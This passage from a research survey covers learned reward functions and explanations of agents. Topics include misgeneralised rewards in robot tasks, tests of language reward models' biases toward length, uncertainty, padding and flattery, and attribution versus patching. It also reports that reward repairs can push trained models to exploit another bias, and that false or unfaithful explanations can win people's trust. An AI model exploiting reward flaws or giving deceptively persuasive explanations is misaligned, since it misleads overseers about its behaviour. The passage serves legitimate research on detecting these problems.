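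| Task | Preferences predicted correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one, so poor policy training doesn't explain these failures.

Almost all the spoon movements recorded for the feeding robot took place in front of the patient's face. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. For positions in front, −d and −|d| rank every movement the same way. But 10 cm behind the mouth, −d is +10 while −|d| is −10. The preference data lacked coverage behind the mouth, where the two rewards differ, and the learned reward picked up the signed distance. As a result, the robot moved the spoon towards the back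 of the patient's head.

Irrelevant inputs made the problem worse. In the reaching task, the true reward ignores joint angles and speeds, but the learned reward used them, and the robot folded its arm and spun. Removing these inputs greatly improved the policy but only slightly improved accuracy on held-out preferences. In some experiments, higher accuracy came with worse behaviour.

### Contrasting two trajectories

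*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) explains a learned reward by showing two short trajectories that start in the same state, with the average reward for each. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a user might guess that the reward penalises swerving.

The program searches for pairs of trajectories that score well on six criteria. The two trajectories should have different rewards but be similar, short and realistic. They should also start at an important decision, and the pair should differ from those already shown.

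The researchers learned a reward function for a grid game about rescuing people from a burning building, and produced 1,000 explanations of that function. They then trained a neural network on the explanations, in place of a human user, to predict the rewards of new trajectories. The explanations brought the network's predictions closer to the learned reward, but the predictions were still imperfect.

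The change of actions causes the change of reward, because the two trajectories are the same before it. It may still be unclear which consequence of the actions matters. The swerving car also gets closer to the other lane, and the reward might depend only on that. Separating the two would require a third trajectory in which the car gets closer to the lane without swerving.

### Changing one attribute of a response

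For language reward models, the equivalent test changes one attribute of a response, such as its length, and keeps everything else the same. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses doesn't isolate the effect of length, since long responses may also be more accurate. Rewriting each response with a language model usually changes other attributes too.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) correct for unintended changes by rewriting each text twice. In one test, they measured whether starting a film review with a vowel changes a reward model's score. The first letter shouldn't matter, but they had added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. A rewrite that started with a consonant scored −5.6, which suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points. But the rewriting model had also fixed the typos. When it rewrote the new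 version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 0, because neither contains typos.

This works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to that of the attribute. Reber and colleagues found that much of several reward models' apparent preference for long responses came from the uncorrected comparison. A reward model designed to reduce bias towards long responses had improved less than it seemed, and may have started to penalise complexity.

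Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a wrong answer to a school mathematics question, together with either a short or a long correct one. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was long, while several newer ones did so less often. The developers had trained these newer models on data chosen to remove the preference for length. All five models were also less accurate when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, with accuracy falling by an average of 22.6%.

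Someone has to think of the attribute before running these tests. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to propose its own explanations of why one response scored higher than another. They test each explanation by adding the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first score rises and the second falls. If the rewriting model also polishes both responses, the polish alone can't produce both results. Length could still confound the test, because adding a feature may lengthen the text and removing it may shorten it.

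For one reward model, 48% of the best explainer's proposals passed, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for an earlier method with a fixed list of attributes. So even after training on the results of such tests, the best explainer gave plausible explanations that failed more than half the time. Padding, formal language and repeating the user's details back to them were among the explanations that passed.

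### Attribution and patching inside a reward model

An analyst with access to a reward model's weights can also ask which of its parts produce the score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compares two ways of answering this on two open models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Each has 32 layers, and each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. Every block adds a vector to a running total h, and the reward is

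r = w · h + b,

where w is a fixed vector. (ArmoRM combines 19 such vectors, and the analysis uses their average.)

Linear attribution gives each block the credit w · v, where v is the vector the block adds. These credits, plus the contributions of the initial input and the constant b, add up to the score. Activation patching is an intervention like those on a policy's activations. It replaces a block's output for the preferred response with its output for the rejected one, runs the rest of the network, and records the change in the score.

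Attribution and ablation can disagree when a later block uses an earlier block's output. Suppose an early block adds 1 in a direction orthogonal to w, and a later block multiplies that number by 5 and adds the result in the direction of w. Attribution gives the early block 0 and the later one 5, but setting the early block's output to 0 lowers the score by 5.

Nadaf ran attribution on about 695 pairs of responses per model. The final feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 96% of the pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness. Patching all 64 blocks takes about half an hour per pair, so the comparison of attribution with patching used only one pair for each of these three qualities. The table gives the correlation between ranking the blocks by the size of their attribution and ranking them by the size of their patching effect, where 1 means identical rankings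 and −1 means opposite ones.

| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 | −0.027 |

In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three feed-forward blocks had the largest attributions, while blocks in the first two layers had the largest patching effects. Attribution therefore didn't show which blocks the score depended on. Three pairs per model are too few to tell how large the disagreement usually is, but they show that a block with a large attribution doesn't necessarily have a large effect.

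Nadaf attributes the small effects of late blocks to redundancy, since other paths can make up for a missing contribution. Redundancy can't fully explain the small effect of the final feed-forward block, because only a normalisation step separates its output from w. Details of the swap, such as how it lines up responses of different lengths, might also matter.

*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that patching results depend on which inputs the analyst contrasts, how large the replaced parts are and how the analyst measures the effect. Replacing one part at a time can also miss parts that work together or back each other up. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) reports that in 171 of 185 experiments on three language models, the predicted interaction between two parts was over ten times more visible when the researchers patched both at once.

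### Does a repaired reward model lead to better behaviour?

If a reward model relies on the wrong feature, developers can try to remove that dependence. Fein and colleagues find the average difference between the final activations for, say, long and short answers, scale it to a vector p of length 1, and replace each activation h with

h − (p · h)p.

This reduced the biases related to length, uncertainty and answer position without significantly lowering accuracy on a general benchmark. The same method did not work well on the biases toward flattery and certain models' writing styles. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) first splits the activations into features that people can interpret. Changing a safety-related feature raised the scores of safety-related responses and left other responses' scores largely unchanged, which is evidence that the reward model uses that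 feature selectively.

Others change the training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has a language model make a response worse in one relevant respect, so that the reward model learns to detect the difference. He et al. instead add a superficial feature to responses that people had rejected. Training on these responses raised one reward model's score on a test of resistance to such features from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%.

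A repaired reward model may score better on a benchmark without leading to better behaviour in the language model trained on it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines how repairs that target one bias can push a language model towards exploiting another, and proves that benchmarks on a fixed set of responses can't reliably detect this. The proof keeps the reward model, the repair and the true reward the same, and varies only the language model that training starts from. Every benchmark score is then identical, but the repair improves the trained model's true reward in some cases and worsens it in others. Telling these cases apart requires testing responses from the language model that will be trained, including those it learns to produce during training.

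## Do causal explanations help people understand agents?

An explanation can earn high ratings without helping anyone understand the agent, just as a repaired reward model can score well on a benchmark without leading to better behaviour. Testing whether an explanation helps requires a study with participants, and few researchers run one. Saulières counted user studies in 55 of 238 works on explainable reinforcement learning. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a smaller survey that found them in 16 of 74 papers.

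### Four things a study can measure

Suppose someone tells the delivery robot's owner that the robot takes the long path because it senses rain. This is false, because the robot responds to the lamp. A study could measure the effect of this explanation in four ways.

| Measure | What the participant does | Can the false explanation score well? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rates how clear and complete the explanation is | Yes, if it sounds reasonable |
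| Trust | Rates how far they would rely on the robot | Yes, since the robot usually does well |
| Prediction of the next action | Says which path the robot will take | Yes, on days when the lamp and the rain agree |
| Identification of a cause or goal | Says what triggers the choice, or what reward the robot trained on | No |

Predictions can reveal the error only if the test includes a case where one possible cause is present without the other, such as a lit lamp on a dry day.

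*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists other drawbacks. A participant may be able to guess the next action, and one action reveals little about a task that takes thousands of them. Testing whether people can identify a goal requires several agents trained on different rewards. Researchers can also ask participants what change to the state would alter the action, but a counterfactual explanation often contains the answer.

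### Predicting what a StarCraft agent does next

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* tested action influence models on 120 people in four groups of 30. The first group only watched videos of the agent playing StarCraft II. The second also read which variables an action was likely to increase. The third received causal explanations and the relevant part of the causal graph. The fourth received a more detailed version, whose graph included smaller component actions.

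Participants watched five 15-second clips and could ask as many "why" and "why not" questions as they liked. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong answer earned 0, for a maximum of 16. In four of the new clips, the agent's behaviour followed a causal chain from the first five, but with different values. The other four required participants to combine several chains.

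| Condition | Mean score out of 16 | p-value for the difference from causal explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 | – |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 | 0.735 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 0.034 |
| No explanation | 8.53 | 0.006 |

The detailed explanations did not lead to significantly better predictions than no explanation (p = 0.097). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the conditions had the same effect. (The paper's text gives the last two p-values in the opposite order from its table.)

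On average, people with causal explanations predicted about 5.5 of the eight actions correctly, compared with 4.2 for people without explanations. Giving no points for "I don't know" barely changed the means, so participants must rarely have chosen it.

Participants also rated the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable explanations. But they didn't report significantly better understanding, even though their predictions were better. Trust didn't differ significantly between the groups either. The researchers suggest that trust may take more interaction to develop, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy player. If it isn't, a good explanation shouldn't raise trust.

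The study is good evidence that the explanations helped people predict the agent, but they may have helped by teaching people the game. Someone who learns that barracks produce soldiers and soldiers attack can often predict a competent agent without knowing what triggers its choices. Experienced StarCraft players didn't score significantly higher, which is some evidence against this possibility, although the simplified scenario differed from the normal game. A better test would include the earlier example of an agent that decides what to build based on the time, since the model's explanations of that agent should lead people to wrong predictions.

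### Explanations that mention later actions

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* tested whether it helps to mention the later action that an agent's current action enables. Each of 90 participants saw three scenarios, with a different type of explanation in each, and answered four questions per scenario. In the first two scenarios, they predicted the agent's next action. In the third, they had to help the agent build something, so they said what they themselves would do next. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

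| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38 | 53 | 60 |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Building together | 46 | 50 | 81 |

Distal explanations led to significantly more correct answers than no explanation in all three scenarios, but they did significantly better than causal explanations only in the building task. In that task, explaining what the agent's action enables may come close to telling participants how to help. This is useful for teamwork, but it doesn't show that participants understood why the agent chose its action.

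The original causal explanations had weaker results than in the first study. They were significantly better than no explanation only in the fighting scenario, where the p-value was 0.019 in a comparison of the proportions of correct answers but 0.056 in a t-test.

More causal information doesn't necessarily help people repair an agent. *ACTER* (2024) compared explanations that only identified the actions responsible for a failure with explanations that also offered alternative actions that could have changed the outcome. Seeing the alternatives didn't make non-experts better at diagnosing or correcting failures. The task required them to follow long chains of events, which may have been too difficult.

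### Eight experts and a causal graph

Zhang and colleagues tested CausalXRL on eight experts, each with more than seven years' experience of real-time strategy games. Each expert answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next in MicroRTS, some with a local causal graph and some without. Without the graph, they could look at earlier game states and Shapley values for each feature. They got 8 of 8 answers right with the graph and 4 of 8 without it.

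The researchers call the results exploratory and say they didn't design the study for statistical comparisons. Even if all 16 answers were independent, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

One question asked which type of blue unit would be affected first if red built more heavy units. A graph with arrows from red heavy units to blue units nearly gives the answer, so a correct response may show only that the expert could read the graph. A better test of the explanation would be to ask how the agent would respond if the researchers changed the game state, then check the answer by running the policy.

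The experts rated the local graphs highly, with averages between 4.00 and 4.75 out of 5 on every question about explanation quality and trust. But the two arrows for the trade-off between heavy and ranged units confused one expert until the experimenter explained them.

### Rating a self-driving car's explanations

Gyevnar and colleagues ran two surveys about CEMA, the method that explains a self-driving car's decisions by simulating possible futures. In the first, 54 people watched animated driving scenes and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. In the second, 200 people rated a mix of CEMA's explanations and the best-rated human ones.

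Participants rated the human explanations 0.22 points lower than CEMA's on a five-point scale when the survey didn't highlight CEMA's, but the difference wasn't significant when it did. The researchers asked half the participants about trust before they saw any explanations and the other half afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group, a small but statistically significant difference. That group had read both kinds of explanation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase was due to CEMA.

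Participants didn't have to predict what the car would do or identify why it acted as it did. The human explanations also came from people who had only watched the animations, so similar ratings don't show that CEMA's explanations were correct. The evidence for correctness comes from the earlier comparison with the developers' explanations.

### Can people tell what an agent is trying to do?

In October 2025, Towers and colleagues published a study with a more demanding task. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward:

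- eating dots
- eating energy pills and the ghosts that these make edible
- staying alive
- losing a life as quickly as possible

Each of 100 participants saw images from the game, each with an explanation of an agent's decision, and chose the agent's goal from the list. They answered four questions for each of four explanation methods and rated their confidence every time. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

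| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given with confidence | Accuracy of confident answers | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

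Here, "with confidence" means the participant chose "confident" or "very confident". Participants felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as they understood the video, but they answered correctly about half as often. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

The reward forecasts helped people identify an agent's goal mainly when the agent was trying to lose a life. Only that agent had negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign. Accuracy for the other goals was close to chance. Towers and colleagues add that two earlier studies, including one that tested the counterfactual images of Huber and colleagues, also found high confidence alongside poor performance.

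None of the four methods used a causal graph, so the study doesn't show how well causal explanations would do. The most successful method showed the agent playing for a while, and in the StarCraft study even the participants who got no explanations saw that. Some participants also found the instructions confusing, and there were only four questions per method. Still, the study is strong evidence against relying on people's ratings of their own understanding instead of testing it.

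### Why a false explanation can satisfy people

People can judge whether an explanation is clear, detailed and consistent with what they know about the environment, but they usually can't check it against the policy. "It runs right to get the coin" is a satisfying explanation of both CoinRun agents described earlier, although it is false for one of them. This explanation can also raise people's trust, because an agent that pursues the coin seems more dependable than one that always runs right.

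People can find an explanation satisfying even when it gives them no new information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age for claiming US retirement benefits in a series of invented cases. During practice, one group received useful explanations of the correct answers, another received explanations with no new information, and a third received none. People rated the empty explanations just as satisfying as the useful ones. But in a later test without explanations, the group that had received useful ones made significantly smaller errors than the group that had received empty ones, which did no better than the group that had received none.

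*Features of Explainability* (2022), a study of explanations for automated classifications, found that people were less satisfied with causal explanations than with counterfactual ones, and trusted them less.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied persuasion more directly. Participants judged a language model's answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, half of which were wrong. Adding an argument for the answer raised acceptance of correct answers from 61% to 75%, and of wrong ones from 53% to 58%. With arguments both for and against, people accepted 68% of the correct answers and 47% of the wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

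Comparing explanations side by side can help people notice a false one. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), when people could compare explanations, they trusted a language model less if it gave deliberately unfaithful ones. This difference disappeared when they rated each response separately, which is closer to how people normally see explanations.

An explanation that perfectly matches an agent's past behaviour can still be deceptive. *How do I fool you?* (2019) proves that an explanation can reproduce all of a model's predictions and still mislead people about which features the model uses. This can happen when the other features reveal the hidden feature's value, as the rain reveals the state of the lamp in the robot's records.

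### Do automatic scores match people's judgements?

*XRL-Bench* (2024) warns that relying too heavily on human judgements can favour persuasive explanations, and evaluates explanations with automatic measures instead. These measures take little effort to apply, but they may not reflect what people value.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) tested this for classifiers, which assign cases to categories. In the study, 167 participants rated 85 counterfactual explanations, such as which features of a mushroom would have to change for the classifier to label it edible. The researchers compared these ratings with seven common metrics, including the number of changed features and the size of the change.

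Across all the explanations, only one metric correlated significantly with overall ratings, and the correlation was weak (0.31). The results also depended on the subject. For mushrooms, people preferred explanations that changed less, while for obesity levels they preferred changes to several unrelated features. For heart disease, no metric correlated significantly with the ratings. Predictions from combined metrics were, on average, worse than always guessing the mean rating.

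These results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where an explanation may cover many actions and delayed effects. They also don't show that the metrics are wrong, because the participants rated how accurate and satisfying the explanations seemed. A metric that doesn't match their ratings could still measure something important about the classifier.

### Testing explanations with a planted cause

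Researchers can avoid relying on ratings by building agents whose causes they already know. For the delivery robot, such a test could work as follows:

1. Train one robot to follow the lamp and another to follow wet ground, by making only the intended cue reliable during training. Check the result by changing each cue separately.
2. Show participants only ordinary days, when both robots behave identically.
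3. Give some participants the explanation produced by the method under test, some an equally fluent explanation that names the wrong cue, and some no explanation.
4. Ask which cue the robot follows and which path it will take when the lamp is lit on a dry day. Also ask for ratings of confidence, satisfaction and trust.

If each participant sees one of the robots at random, guessing the cue gives 50% accuracy. A method that describes only the environment can't improve on this, because it gives the same explanation for both robots. People might still find that explanation very satisfying. The group with the false explanation shows how much good writing alone can raise the ratings, and whether it makes people confident in the wrong cue.

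Olson and colleagues ran a similar test with the Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship. Non-experts watched two agents play, with and without counterfactual images, and had to say which one was flawed. The ship never moved in the flawed agent's counterfactual images, so participants had to notice the lack of movement across several images to identify that agent.

Picking out the flawed agent is also easier than identifying its flaw, because the flawed agent may play worse. Asking people what the agent can't see would test whether they had found the cause. An open question would be harder than a multiple-choice one but more realistic, since people investigating a real failure don't start with a list that is sure to contain the cause.
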